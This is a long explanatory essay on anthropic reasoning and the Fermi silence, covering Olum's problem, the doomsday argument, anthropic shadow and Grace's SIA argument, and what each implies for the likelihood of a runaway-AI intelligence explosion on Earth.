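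### Olum's problem

Olum (2004), in *Conflict between anthropic reasoning and observation*, posed this puzzle for large civilisations of any kind. Inflation implies an infinite universe, which should contain civilisations billions of years older than ours, and some of them should have filled their galaxies. Our galaxy has about 10¹¹ stars. If 1% of them have a planet worth settling, and each planet holds 10¹⁰ people, roughly as many as the Earth, a civilisation that filled the galaxy would have 10¹⁹ people, a billion times our population.

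Olum then assumes that only 10% of the civilisations existing now are this large. In every ten civilisations, the nine small ones have 9 × 10¹⁰ people in total and the large one has 10¹⁹. Only about one person in 100 million therefore belongs to a small civilisation, as we do.

Olum thinks these assumptions are cautious. A civilisation probably spends only a short time at our stage before it dies out or spreads, so small civilisations should make up less than 90% of the total. Some large civilisations might also fill ten million galaxies instead of one, or use all of their stars' light instead of the billionth or so that falls on a planet like ours. He concludes that at most one observer in a billion lives in a civilisation like ours.

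To compare infinite numbers of observers, Olum counts those inside an enormous sphere and lets the sphere grow. The infinite universe matters mainly because it guarantees that large civilisations exist. A finite universe with many civilisations would give much the same answer. A large civilisation would be unlikely only if the whole universe contained no more than about ten civilisations.

Minds created by runaway AI could make the problem far worse. A human brain uses about 20 watts. An AI using all the Sun's power could run about 2 × 10²⁵ equally efficient minds, or two million billion times the Earth's population. Even if only one civilisation in a trillion produced such an AI, and the AI never left its star, its minds would outnumber the people in all the other civilisations by about 2,000 to one.

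### Could runaway AI be rare enough?

We would be typical observers if almost no civilisation grew large. On Olum's figures, fewer than about one in a billion could do so, and he finds it hard to see what would stop all the others. His best suggestion is a series of obstacles. If nuclear war, dangerous technology, a loss of individuality and a lack of interest in settling the galaxy each stopped 90% of civilisations, five more equally strong obstacles would be enough, though he calls even this "somewhat of a stretch".

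Only a filter that comes after our stage helps explain why we live before an intelligence explosion. An earlier filter reduces the numbers of small and large civilisations by the same factor, so the ratio between them stays the same. If life rarely begins, that could explain why we see no other civilisations, but in an infinite universe it would not explain why we are not among the minds in a large one.

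Ćirković, in *Too Early?*, replies that few civilisations have become large *so far*. The early universe was more hostile to life, with fewer of the elements that make rocky planets and more gamma-ray bursts, explosions that could sterilise much of a galaxy. In his model, the chance that a small civilisation has become large by time t is

p(t) = p₀ (1 − exp(−t/τ)),

where p₀ is the chance in a mature universe and τ measures how slowly conditions improve. If τ is very long compared with the age of the universe, hardly any civilisation has had the opportunity.

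The trouble is that, with p₀ at 10% and t at ten billion years, p falls to one in a billion only if τ is about 10¹⁸ years. If τ were ten billion years, about 6% of civilisations would already be large, and their people would outnumber everyone else by tens of millions to one. Ćirković allows for several slow steps in a row, which would permit shorter timescales, such as eight steps with a τ of 100 billion years each. But his examples include the evolution of complex life and intelligence, which small civilisations need as much as large ones.

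He also accepts that the problem will return in the distant future. Anyone who counts future observers already faces it. Olum thinks that counting them makes the conflict worse, because expanding civilisations will keep growing.

### Which minds should we count?

A runaway AI might fill a galaxy without creating many minds. If it ran one mind per star, it would have 10¹¹ minds, only ten times the Earth's population. If 10% of civilisations produced such an AI, these AIs' minds would make up about half of all observers, and our position would not be unusual. Olum considers the similar possibility that an advanced civilisation might consist of one individual per planet, or even one in total.

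Its machines might also not be conscious. If consciousness required living cells, no AI would add to the number of observers. This is a stronger answer than one based on the AI's choices, because it would apply to every AI. But people might still spread through a galaxy without changing their nature, or with an AI looking after them, and Olum's argument requires this to happen only about once in a billion civilisations. Nobody knows whether machines can be conscious, so this answer may remove the AI version of the problem but leave Olum's original one.

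If an AI is simulating us, we are already among the minds it runs. But unless a good share of those minds live in simulations like ours without knowing it, it is still surprising that we seem to live before an intelligence explosion.

Another answer is to leave minds in large civilisations out of our reference class, perhaps because they settled such questions long ago and no longer wonder about them. Olum objects with an example from particle physics. When he was writing, physicists had not found the Higgs particle and had ruled out a low mass for it, because their accelerators would almost certainly have produced a low-mass Higgs. In an infinite universe, some unlucky civilisations would fail to find even a low-mass Higgs. If we compared ourselves only with civilisations still looking for the particle, we could infer nothing about its mass from our failure to find it. Anyone who excludes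 minds in large civilisations therefore needs a reason that doesn't also exclude physicists who have found the particle.

The same example counts against abandoning typicality altogether. Without typicality, we could hardly ever reject a theory, because even one that makes our observations extremely unlikely usually still makes them possible for somebody.

We could instead assume that we live in a typical civilisation, regardless of how many people each contains. We would then have a 90% chance of living in a small one, on Olum's figures. Olum replies with an experiment in which people join groups of either 10 or 1,000, with equal numbers of groups of each size. About 99% of participants are in the large groups, so someone in a small group should be surprised, and discussing it with the other nine members should not change that. Pimbblet, in *Defining civilization utilizing anthropic reasoning*,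 would count only observers we have actually detected, which makes us typical by definition. This avoids the problem without explaining it, since we may have failed to detect the others.

SIA solves this problem better. Suppose one theory says that no civilisation grows large and another says that 10% do. Under SSA, with everyone in the reference class, our position is about 100 million times less likely on the second theory, so we should strongly favour the first. SIA counts only observers in our situation, and both theories predict nearly the same number of them, so the odds hardly change. Olum's problem is therefore strong evidence against runaway AI that creates many minds only if we accept SSA and put those minds in the same reference class as ours.

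### The doomsday argument

The doomsday argument, which Brandon Carter and the philosopher John Leslie developed, applies the same reasoning to our future. Roughly 100 billion people have lived so far. Suppose the total number who will ever live is equally likely, at first, to be 200 billion or 200 trillion. A random person's chance of having our exact place in the order of births is 1 in 200 billion if the smaller total is right, and 1 in 200 trillion if the larger one is. Our place in the order therefore favours the smaller total, and so the shorter future, by 1,000 to one, which raises its probability from 50% to 99.9%.

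If the reference class includes AI minds, the argument seems to make a populous intelligence explosion on Earth very unlikely. If 2 × 10²⁵ minds were to follow us, our chance of being among the first 100 billion would be 1 in 200 trillion. The astrophysicist Richard Gott drew a similar conclusion about other civilisations in 1993. Ćirković quotes him as arguing that if some "supercivilisations" could have infinitely many observers, the share of ordinary civilisations that become supercivilisations must go to zero.

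The doomsday argument predicts only that few members of our reference class will come after us, which does not require a disaster. An intelligence explosion that replaced people with unconscious machines would fit this prediction, as would a small population that survived for a very long time. Olum adds that the argument does not identify what would make civilisations short-lived, so anyone who accepts it still has to find a cause.

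The self-indication assumption (SIA) cancels the doomsday argument. It first makes the theory with 200 trillion people 1,000 times more likely, and our early place in the birth order then brings the odds back to even. According to the online essay *Against Anthropic Shadow*, Bostrom rejects the doomsday argument because it works only with a very inclusive reference class, and he thinks a respectable conclusion should not depend so heavily on that choice.

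*Doomsday rings twice* (Mogensen, 2019) examines a variant of the doomsday argument based on importance instead of birth order. If our era decides the whole future of life on Earth, we are among the most important people who will ever live. That seems very unlikely in advance, so we should be more confident that humanity will not outlast this era. Mogensen argues that this variant avoids the crucial flaw in the original, though he thinks there is a way to resist the variant too.

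### The youngness paradox

Olum could compare observers by counting them inside a growing sphere because he was considering one infinite space. Counting across pocket universes is harder. Guth, in *Eternal inflation and its implications*, explains why with whole numbers. In the usual order, half of them are odd. But we could also write them as

1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4, 9, 11, 6, …

with two odd numbers before each even one. Every whole number still appears exactly once, yet if we stop after a great many entries, about two thirds are odd. The share of pocket universes that contain runaway AI depends on the order of counting in the same way. This is the measure problem.

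The obvious way to order pocket universes is by when they form, so we might choose a cutoff time and count only what comes before it. Guth shows that the most straightforward version of this leads to what he calls the youngness paradox. Inflating space grows so quickly that the number of pocket universes rises every second by a factor of about exp(10³⁷), a number with more than 10³⁶ digits. Whatever cutoff we choose, almost all the pockets we count will therefore have only just formed.

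Suppose a civilisation needs at least a certain time after its pocket forms to become as advanced as ours. Since we exist, our pocket must be at least that old. For another civilisation in our visible universe to be one second ahead of us, the pocket must be at least one second older than that. Pockets that meet only the first condition outnumber those that also meet the second by about exp(10³⁷) to one. We should therefore be practically certain that no civilisation we could ever see is even one second more advanced than ours.

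This would explain why we see no runaway AI, and it would also solve Olum's problem. Minds that appeared one second later than we did would have to be exp(10³⁷) times as numerous to offset the delay, and no galaxy could hold nearly that many.

Guth suggests that this might explain why searches for alien signals have failed, but thinks it far more plausible that the measure is wrong. The measure's other predictions also suggest that it is wrong. *Eternal Inflation, Global Time Cutoff Measures, and a Probability Paradox* (2011) reports Tegmark's calculation for the cosmic microwave background, which cools as a universe ages. Under this measure, the chance of finding it below 3 kelvins would be 1 in 10 to the power of 10⁵⁶, yet we observe 2.7 kelvins. *Boltzmann babies in the proper time measure* (2007) tests several ways to repair the measure and finds no simple one that fits what we see.

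*Inflationary paradigm after Planck 2013* (2013) calls the measure "emphatically ruled out by observation" and describes a replacement that also stops the count at a fixed time, but measures time by how much space has stretched instead of by clocks. The number of pockets then grows over billions of years rather than tiny fractions of a second. If the timescale is 14 billion years, pockets old enough to contain an AI with a billion-year head start are only about 7% less common than they would otherwise be, which is much too small an effect to explain an empty sky.

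Part of the paradox comes from assuming that distant pockets have a definite order in time. Easther and Lim (2007), in *The Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*, show that when inflating space looks the same at all times, a given pocket is young under one definition of "now" and old under another. The paradox returns if some physical feature of that space acts as a universal clock.

Physicists have proposed many other measures, and *Directed Percolation Criticality in Eternal Inflation* (2023) argues that choosing between them amounts to choosing different starting probabilities. *Eternal inflation near inflection points* (2025) notes that some people also deny that we should treat ourselves as random observers drawn from the whole volume of space. *A gentle introduction to the cosmological multiverse* (Janssen, 2026) still describes the problem as unsolved. Until someone solves it, nobody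 can say what share of all minds in an inflating multiverse live after an intelligence explosion.

### Anthropic shadow

If an intelligence explosion killed everyone, nobody would be left to look back on it. We might therefore learn little about the danger from the fact that none has happened.

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, developed this idea for natural disasters. If a disaster has probability P, and humans survive it with probability Q, the chance that survivors find it in their past is

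PQ / (1 − P + PQ).

This formula gives the 9% in the earlier discussion of Bailey's argument, where the disaster's true probability was 50%, 5.5 times as high. The gap grows as Q falls. When Q is zero, survivors never find such a disaster in their past, and Ćirković and colleagues conclude that history then gives us no basis for confidence about the risk. They call the missing part of the record the anthropic shadow. For example, geologists could not discover that an asteroid 100 kilometres wide had hit the Earth in the last million years, because humans would not exist if one had.

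Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts the formula but not the conclusion. Survivors see fewer disasters than the true rate would suggest, but their survival is also evidence that the rate is low, and the two effects cancel.

To see how, imagine a planet where nine out of ten supervolcanic eruptions would end all life. The chance of an eruption in each age is either 1 in 2 or 1 in 11, and both are equally likely to begin with. After 11 ages, the inhabitants are alive and find traces of one eruption:

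- Their survival favours the lower rate by about 281 to one.
- Given that they survived, finding one eruption favours the higher rate by about 3.9 to one.
- Together, the evidence favours the lower rate by about 72 to one.

They would get the same 72 to one if eruptions were harmless, so they can ignore the anthropic shadow and estimate the eruption rate from the geological record as usual.

Thomas also imagines an observer on Mars who is in no danger from volcanoes on Earth. She could have seen life on Earth end, whereas no human could have looked back on it. But once she has studied Earth's history, she has the same evidence about volcanoes as humans do, and Thomas sees no reason for her to reach a different estimate.

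A defender of the anthropic shadow could insist that we should treat our own existence as guaranteed, and so never as evidence. *Against Anthropic Shadow* tests this with Russian roulette. One gun fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other fires once in 1,000. A player picks one at random, pulls the trigger and survives. If survival were not evidence of which gun the player had picked, it would not matter which one they used for a second round. But players who always keep the same gun have about a 50% chance of surviving both rounds, while those who always switch have about a 1 in 1,000 chance.

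According to the essay, the shadow can exist under SSA, but only if there are many inhabited planets and the reference class contains only observers at the same point in their planet's history. With enough planets, somebody always survives to that point, so the existence of survivors is no evidence about the risk. With a wider reference class, survival is evidence again, and under SIA there is no shadow whichever class is used. The shadow therefore depends on the choice of reference class as much as the doomsday argument does.

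### Do we survive only in branches without an explosion?

The anthropic shadow argument only works if some observers are guaranteed to survive, and quantum branching might guarantee this. On this view, runaway AI has arisen in many branches and killed everyone it could reach. We find ourselves in a branch without it because nobody is alive in the others to notice.

Our survival can be evidence about how dangerous an explosion is, even if other quantum branches exist. Suppose that by now an explosion has killed everyone in either 99% or 1% of the branches that split from our recent past, weighted by their share of the total quantum state. On Thomas's reasoning, our survival is 99 times more likely in the 1% case, just as it would be if there were only one branch and its fate were a matter of chance. Someone who thinks only the existence of survivors matters would learn nothing from being alive,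 because there are survivors in both cases.

Observer selection also could not hide an intelligence explosion entirely, because people in branches where one occurred would see at least the beginning of it unless the AI killed everyone instantly. If the AI spared its makers or created conscious minds, those branches would contain observers who knew that an explosion had happened, perhaps far more observers than our branch contains. A simpler explanation for why we don't live after an explosion is that nobody on Earth has yet built an AI that could start one. Supervolcanoes have threatened life for billions of years, but Earth has had hardly any chances for an intelligence explosion, so there is little evidence that an anthropic shadow could distort.

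Distant AI is different because it could kill its makers without killing us. If an AI in another galaxy did so and covered their stars with machinery, we would still be here to detect its waste heat. Q would be 1 for us, and the formula in *Anthropic Shadow* then gives survivors the true probability. Ćirković and colleagues make a similar point about exploding stars. Astronomers can count explosions in other galaxies, which do not threaten us, and so reduce the bias in the Earth's own record.

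Anthropic shadow could hide a distant AI only if that AI would have killed us or prevented us from existing, and to do either it would have had to reach us. An expansion front moving at close to the speed of light could reach us soon after becoming visible. But most slower fronts in our past light cone would still be on their way, and an AI that stayed in its own galaxy would never arrive. So when astronomers look at 100,000 galaxies and find none that AI has almost completely enclosed, that is ordinary evidence that such AI is rare, whether or not anthropic shadow exists.

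## What does the silence imply for an intelligence explosion on Earth?

If runaway AI is rare elsewhere, whatever makes it rare may also prevent an intelligence explosion here. Stuart Armstrong (2014), in *The Great Filter is early, or AI is hard*, turned this idea into a dilemma in a forum post of only a few lines:

1. Once somebody builds AI, it can easily colonise the universe.
2. Nobody has colonised our part of it, so the Great Filter must stop almost every civilisation before it builds AI.
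3. If AI is easy, we may be about to build it, which leaves little room for a filter between our present stage and AI.
4. Either the filter is therefore behind us, or AI is hard.

If the filter is not behind us, AI has to be hard for almost every civilization. But a commenter pointed out that some species might have brains that are relatively easy to scan and simulate, giving them a shortcut to AI.

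Either half of the dilemma could be true. Suppose someone starts with a 50% chance that AI is easy and, independently, a 50% chance of an early filter. The silence rules out easy AI without an early filter. Three equally likely combinations remain, and AI is easy in only one of them, so the probability of easy AI falls to 33%. If the early filter had started at 90%, it would fall only to 47%. If we later learned that AI is easy, we would have to conclude that the filter is early.

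### Is there a third possibility?

The first reply to Armstrong's post was that its conclusion sounds too certain. An empty sky means something surprising is true, so we should also consider explanations that seemed unlikely at first, such as a mistake in our astrophysics. Suppose someone initially assigns a 5% probability to an early filter, 5% to AI being hard to build, 2% to space travel being impossible, and the remaining 88% to a sky full of visible AI. The silence rules out the last possibility, which raises the probability that space travel is impossible from 2% to 17%.

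Other commenters doubted that machines could travel between stars and copy themselves. One argued that everything that reproduces on Earth is surrounded by materials and energy, whereas a starship would have to rely on its own supplies for thousands of years. He also thought that spacecraft failed within decades. Another replied that three of the five probes built for the outer solar system were still working, including both Voyagers, launched in 1977. By then, though, Voyager 1 had covered only about one two-thousandth of the distance to the nearest star.

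An AI might also be able to leave its solar system but have no reason to. A commenter suggested that most dangerous AIs would be failed prototypes or weapons, built with goals limited to one planet. Others replied that an AI can always use more energy, even for a local goal, if only to become more certain that it has succeeded. For example, an AI that had to make a trillion paperclips might keep checking its count forever. But energy from another star would arrive too late to help with most local tasks, so their argument is plausible for some AIs but probably not all.

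If space travel is impossible or AI doesn't spread through space, the silence is no evidence against an intelligence explosion on Earth. The explosion could happen here and kill everyone without being visible from another galaxy.

A third suggestion is that civilisations nearly always destroy themselves just before they build superintelligent AI, which would prevent an intelligence explosion even if AI were only 50 years away for a civilisation like ours. One objection is that different civilisations would develop technologies in different orders, so the destructive technology would have to come just before superintelligent AI almost everywhere. This is easiest to imagine if that technology were an earlier form of AI, such as AI-powered weapons.

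### Grace's argument from SIA

Armstrong's dilemma does not favour either an early filter or hard AI, but the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA) counts against an early filter. *SIA doomsday* (Grace, 2010) compares possible worlds with the filter in different places. SIA favours the worlds with a late filter because more civilisations reach our stage in them.

Grace also applied this reasoning to AI. If an intelligence explosion on Earth took over the reachable universe, our star would have passed the whole Great Filter. Nobody else in roughly our past light cone could have done the same, since their AI would already have transformed our surroundings. The entire filter would therefore be behind us, and very few civilisations could have reached our stage.

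Consider two hypotheses that are equally likely to begin with:

- **Hypothesis A:** We cause an intelligence explosion that spreads through space, and ours is the only civilisation in our past light cone to reach this stage.
- **Hypothesis B:** A late filter stops 999 civilisations in 1,000, and 1,000 reach this stage.

SIA multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by the number of civilisations in our situation, so B becomes 1,000 times more likely than A. Under B, we would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the civilisation that gets through. Our total chance of causing an explosion that spreads is therefore about 0.2%. Even someone who started out 99% sure of A would end up only 9% sure of it.

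The silence makes an intelligence explosion on Earth less likely, whether the AI would serve its makers or kill them, because both kinds of AI could spread. But the late filter may instead be some other way for civilisations to die, so this is not good news. Hanson wrote in *Very Bad News* that Grace's argument had drastically increased his estimate of the risk to humanity, and that he was now far more eager to improve refuges.

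Armstrong accepted the argument at first, then objected in *SIA won't doom you* (2010) that it ignores time. What we can infer from silence depends on the Galaxy's age, which we know roughly. If the Galaxy became safe for complex life only recently, a thousand civilisations might be reaching our stage together, none having had time to spread. SIA would favour this possibility, which requires no late filter, as strongly as hypothesis B.

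Finnveden (2019), in *Quantifying anthropic effects on the Fermi paradox*, considers whether a decline in gamma-ray bursts, which may once have sterilised much of each galaxy, could have caused the change from hostile to safe. He doubts that the change could have been fast enough, because galaxies of different types would have become safe at different times. The objection shows that SIA does not strictly require a late filter, but the known alternative depends on a convenient coincidence.

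### What does SSA imply?

Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), Grace's answer depends on whether the reference class includes AIs. We should strongly expect no explosion if it does, and strongly expect one if it doesn't. Both results come from the doomsday argument, which makes it unlikely that many members of our class will come after us.

For example, suppose three futures are equally likely. In the first, an intelligence explosion soon replaces people with 2 × 10²⁵ AI minds. In the second, people soon die out for some other reason. In both cases, 200 billion people ever live. In the third, people survive without an explosion until 200 trillion have lived.

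| Future | Before | SSA, without AIs in the class | SSA, with AIs in the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explosion soon | 33% | 50% | about 1 in 100 trillion |
| Extinction soon, without an explosion | 33% | 50% | 99.9% |
| Long human future | 33% | 0.05% | 0.1% |

If the reference class excludes AIs, an intelligence explosion becomes more probable relative to a long human future, but not relative to other causes of extinction. Grace's claim that we should strongly expect an explosion therefore needs a further reason to think that AI is the most probable cause of extinction.

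Grace's *Anthropic Reasoning in the Great Filter* compared SIA and SSA with a third rule for reasoning about our position. All three implied that extinction is a greater risk than people would otherwise think, although the results under SSA depended on the details of the model.

### Counting civilisations across the whole universe

Grace's comparison covers one past light cone, in which a single expanding AI could prevent every other civilisation from existing. In a much larger universe, many civilisations can reach our stage beyond the range of any expansion front. So we need to count all the civilisations that would otherwise reach our stage and subtract those that expansion fronts prevent.

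Let h be the rate at which civilisations reach our stage, and q the chance that each goes on to expand. Fronts start at a rate of qh. In the model that Olson and Ord use, the number of young civilisations in untouched galaxies is proportional to

h exp(−kqh),

where k depends on the speed of the fronts and the time they have had to spread. If every order of magnitude of h is equally likely to begin with, we can add up the contributions from all values of h:

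∫ h exp(−kqh) dh/h = 1/(kq).

SIA therefore divides the starting probability of each q by q. The probability of q = 0.001 rises by a factor of 1,000 relative to that of q = 1, as in Grace's example, so her conclusion still holds with the larger count.

How much a forecast changes depends heavily on how small a value of q the forecaster will consider. This table applies the rule to four starting points and gives the chance that a civilisation like ours expands.

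| How the starting probability is spread | Lowest q considered | Chance of expanding before SIA | Chance after SIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly over all values of q | 1% | 51% | 21% |
| Evenly over all values of q | 1 in a million | 50% | 7.2% |
| Evenly over orders of magnitude | 1% | 21% | 4.7% |
| Evenly over orders of magnitude | 1 in a million | 7.2% | 0.0014% |

The preference for small values of q has a limit, because there cannot be more civilisations than places for them to arise. For example, if there is one front for every million galaxies of 100 billion stars, and each star produces at most one civilisation, lowering q below 10⁻¹⁷ would not allow any more civilisations.

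Olson and Ord also split q into a series of challenges, such as surviving until fast spacecraft exist and then choosing to use them. SIA lowers our estimate of the chance of passing each one, so we can't assume that most civilisations survive and just decide to stay at home. The argument applies to challenges that all civilisations face, not to dangers peculiar to Earth.

### Does the late filter survive in fuller models?

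Finnveden started from the uncertainties about life that Sandberg, Drexler and Ord had used, then added SIA and the fact that no other civilisation has reached our galaxy. SIA makes it more likely that civilisations are common, while their absence from our galaxy limits how many can have expanded. Together, these point to a fairly narrow range for the number of expanding civilisations.

Finnveden then simulated expansion at 80% of light speed. On average, civilisations or AI from elsewhere had taken 95% of the space we could reach before anything from Earth arrived. Earth reached the other 5% first, but others would eventually have reached about two thirds of that too.

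We can't use these figures to test whether a late filter exists. Finnveden agrees that SIA gives a lot of weight to one, but sets aside the cases in which expansion is almost impossible, because our actions would then have little effect on the distant future. In the remaining cases, if the late filter were ten times stronger and civilisations at our stage were ten times as common, the number of expanding civilisations would stay the same. The simulation would then give much the same picture of the universe, but our own chance of getting past the filter would be ten times lower.

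In 2022 Tristan Cook of the Center on Long-Term Risk extended the grabby aliens model to include uncertainty about how fast civilisations spread, how hard it is for them to evolve and how likely they are to expand. In his million random trials, the world that best fits our situation has about 7,000 expanding civilisations in each volume the size of the observable universe. About 2.5% of civilisations like ours expand in that world. Expanding civilisations control about 22% of space, but Earth would probably not see one for over a billion years.

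The late-filter conclusion therefore holds in Cook's model, though the exact figure partly reflects his decision not to consider chances below 1%. His expanding civilisations include any AI that destroys its makers and then spreads, so the other 97.5% of civilisations have produced nothing that spreads, not even a runaway AI.

Under SSA, with a reference class of observers in civilisations that have not yet expanded, Cook puts the probability that we are alone in the observable universe between 64% and 92%, depending on how easily he assumes life arises. Under SIA, he puts it below 0.1%. If we are alone, an early filter can explain the silence, and we can infer little about our chance of expanding. Hanson and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion with the same version of SSA, and Hanson defends their analysis in *Cook's Critique of Our Earliness Argument*.

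### Betting on a future instead of predicting it

Finnveden and Cook both prefer to ask how we should act. They reason that every exact copy of you in an infinite universe will make the same choice as you, so you should consider what all those choices achieve together. This can give different practical advice from a probability calculated with SIA.

Suppose that in one world, 1,000 civilisations contain a copy of you, but only one of them expands. In another, only one civilisation contains a copy of you, and it expands. The self-indication assumption (SIA) favours the first world by 1,000 to one. Yet each world has exactly one civilisation in which your choice could influence a vast future, so someone who wants to maximise total welfare should give the two worlds about equal weight.

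Cook gives an example of a world such a person should bet on, in which about 90% of civilisations like ours expand, compared with 2.5% in his best-fitting world. This person can largely ignore the late filter when making decisions, even though it is no less probable. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today would have no reason to ignore it.

### What if simulations outnumber the originals?

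Under SIA, everyone in our situation counts, including simulated people who cannot tell they are simulated. *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument* uses this point to challenge the link between SIA and a late filter.

In Grace's example, one civilisation gets past the filter under both hypotheses. Suppose it, or its AI, then runs one million simulations of civilisations at our stage. There would be 1,000,001 civilisations in our situation under hypothesis A (one original and a million simulations) and 1,001,000 under hypothesis B. SIA would then favour B by only about 1.001 to one, instead of 1,000 to one.

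A commenter on Cook's model adds that simulations could even make us unusually likely to belong to an expanding civilisation. If successful civilisations mostly simulate their own past, most simulated people are copies of people whose civilisation later expanded. But the simulated people might not share that future, because whoever runs the simulation could stop it before the intelligence explosion.

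Followers of SIA can avoid this result if they think that simulated people would not be conscious or that hardly anyone would create them. Otherwise, they have much stronger evidence that they are simulated than that there is a late filter. Grace's argument therefore depends on a claim about simulations as well as a rule for counting observers.

### Less danger from AI, more from something else?

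*UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* treats the silence as substantial evidence that AI makes up a smaller share of the dangers we face. That share can fall a lot without AI becoming much less dangerous. Suppose someone gives a 10% chance that expanding AI will destroy us, a 10% chance that another late filter will, and an 80% chance that neither will. If the silence is three times as likely when there is another late filter as in the other two cases, AI's share of the danger falls from 50% to 25%, mostly because the chance that the other filter destroys us rises from 10% to 25%. The chance that AI destroys us falls only from 10% to 8.3%.

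*Why I am not too worried about AIpocalypse* goes further, arguing that, unless we are unique, something must stop civilisations from growing before they reach 100,000 to ten million times our present scale, and that this limit leaves little reason to worry about AI that consumes resources without end. The argument depends mostly on our not being unique. If life or intelligence almost never arises, we could be the first in our region to reach this stage, and our AI need not face any such limit.

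In *When two existential risks are better than one* (2018), the economist James Miller argues that unfriendly AI and the Great Filter are anti-correlated, since at most one of them can destroy us. He concludes that convincing evidence for both should possibly make us more optimistic than convincing evidence for only one.

This can happen if seeing two warnings suggests that our warnings are unreliable. Suppose AI has a 10% chance of destroying us, another filter has a 10% chance, and nothing else can, so our chance of survival is 80%. Suppose also that our judgement is equally likely to be perfect or worthless. Perfect judgement gives a warning only for the danger that is real, while worthless judgement gives each warning independently half the time, whatever the real danger. After one warning, our chance of survival is 57%. After both, we know that our judgement is worthless, because at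 most one of the dangers can be real, and the chance returns to 80%.

The result reverses if each warning is useful evidence with its own source of error. If each is ten times as likely to appear when its danger is real, the chance of survival is 42% after one warning and 29% after two. So Miller's "possibly" is important. Worrying evidence from AI laboratories and about engineered viruses, for example, does not cancel out just because the two dangers cannot both destroy us.

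### Would a multiverse favour other late filters?

One participant in an online discussion suggested that most civilisations like ours live in universes whose physics creates a late filter other than AI. With such a filter, civilisations keep appearing and dying out without preventing later ones from arising. Otherwise, intelligent life soon turns into something outside our reference class and uses up the resources that later civilisations would need.

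Universes with such a filter could be rare and still contain most civilisations at our stage, so a typical civilisation at that stage may not live in the most common kind of universe.

Civilisations would have to meet the filter before they build expanding AI. The discussion's example is a particle collider that creates a dangerous black hole, in a universe where building the collider is much easier than foreseeing the result. The disaster would also have to stay local, because destruction that spread at nearly the speed of light would remove later civilisations just as expanding AI does.

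The participant who made the suggestion recommended looking for ruins of dead alien civilisations, which might reveal the danger in time. Such ruins would be useful evidence, but the argument itself gives little reason to expect such a trap. It works only if universes with the right filter are common enough for their extra civilisations to matter, and nobody knows how common they are. The participant also admitted that "our reference class" was deliberately vague. In an infinite multiverse, the measure problem makes even the number of civilisations uncertain.

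### How far should a forecast move?

Without SIA, the silence can lower the probability of an explosion only moderately. *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument* notes that there was already a substantial chance of an early filter, so an empty sky would not be very surprising even without a late one. Using optimistic values for everything except the origin of life, Sandberg, Drexler and Ord found a 32% chance that we are alone in the observable universe. With that figure, the silence favours a late filter by at most about three to one. Someone who began with a 50% chance that civilisations like ours usually produce AI that spreads should therefore still give it at least 24%. With their lower estimate of a 10% chance that we are alone, it could fall to 9%.

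SIA can justify a much bigger change, but few people should be certain of SIA. Suppose a forecaster starts with a 50% chance of an explosion that spreads, and gives a 20% chance that SIA is right and simulations do not undercut it. With Grace's numbers, SIA alone would lower the forecast to 0.2%. If the forecast otherwise stays at 50%, the weighted average is about 40%.

Olson and Ord propose a test of SIA that does not require waiting for an explosion. In their model, SIA also favours slow expansion, so it predicts that very fast spacecraft will be surprisingly difficult to develop. If so, Breakthrough Starshot, a project to send tiny probes to another star at 20% of light speed, should run into frustrating problems. If much faster craft proved practical for long journeys, that would count against both SIA and the extra danger it predicts for humanity. Failure would be weaker evidence for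 SIA, because it could have many ordinary causes.

Direct evidence about AI can outweigh odds as high as 1,000 to one. Suppose civilisations fail under hypothesis B because 999 in 1,000 never get AI research to sustain its own acceleration. If we saw that acceleration on Earth, the observation would be 1,000 times more likely under A than under B. The two hypotheses would then be equally likely again, so a forecaster could not use the silence to dismiss the observation. But if the filter came later, for example because the AI always destroyed itself along with its makers, the explosion would be equally likely under both hypotheses, and the odds would stay at 1,000 to one that something would stop the AI from spreading.

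A forecast of the next few years should therefore give far more weight to measurements of whether AI is speeding up AI research than to the silence. The silence is equally consistent with an intelligence explosion next year that never leaves the solar system and with no explosion for a century.
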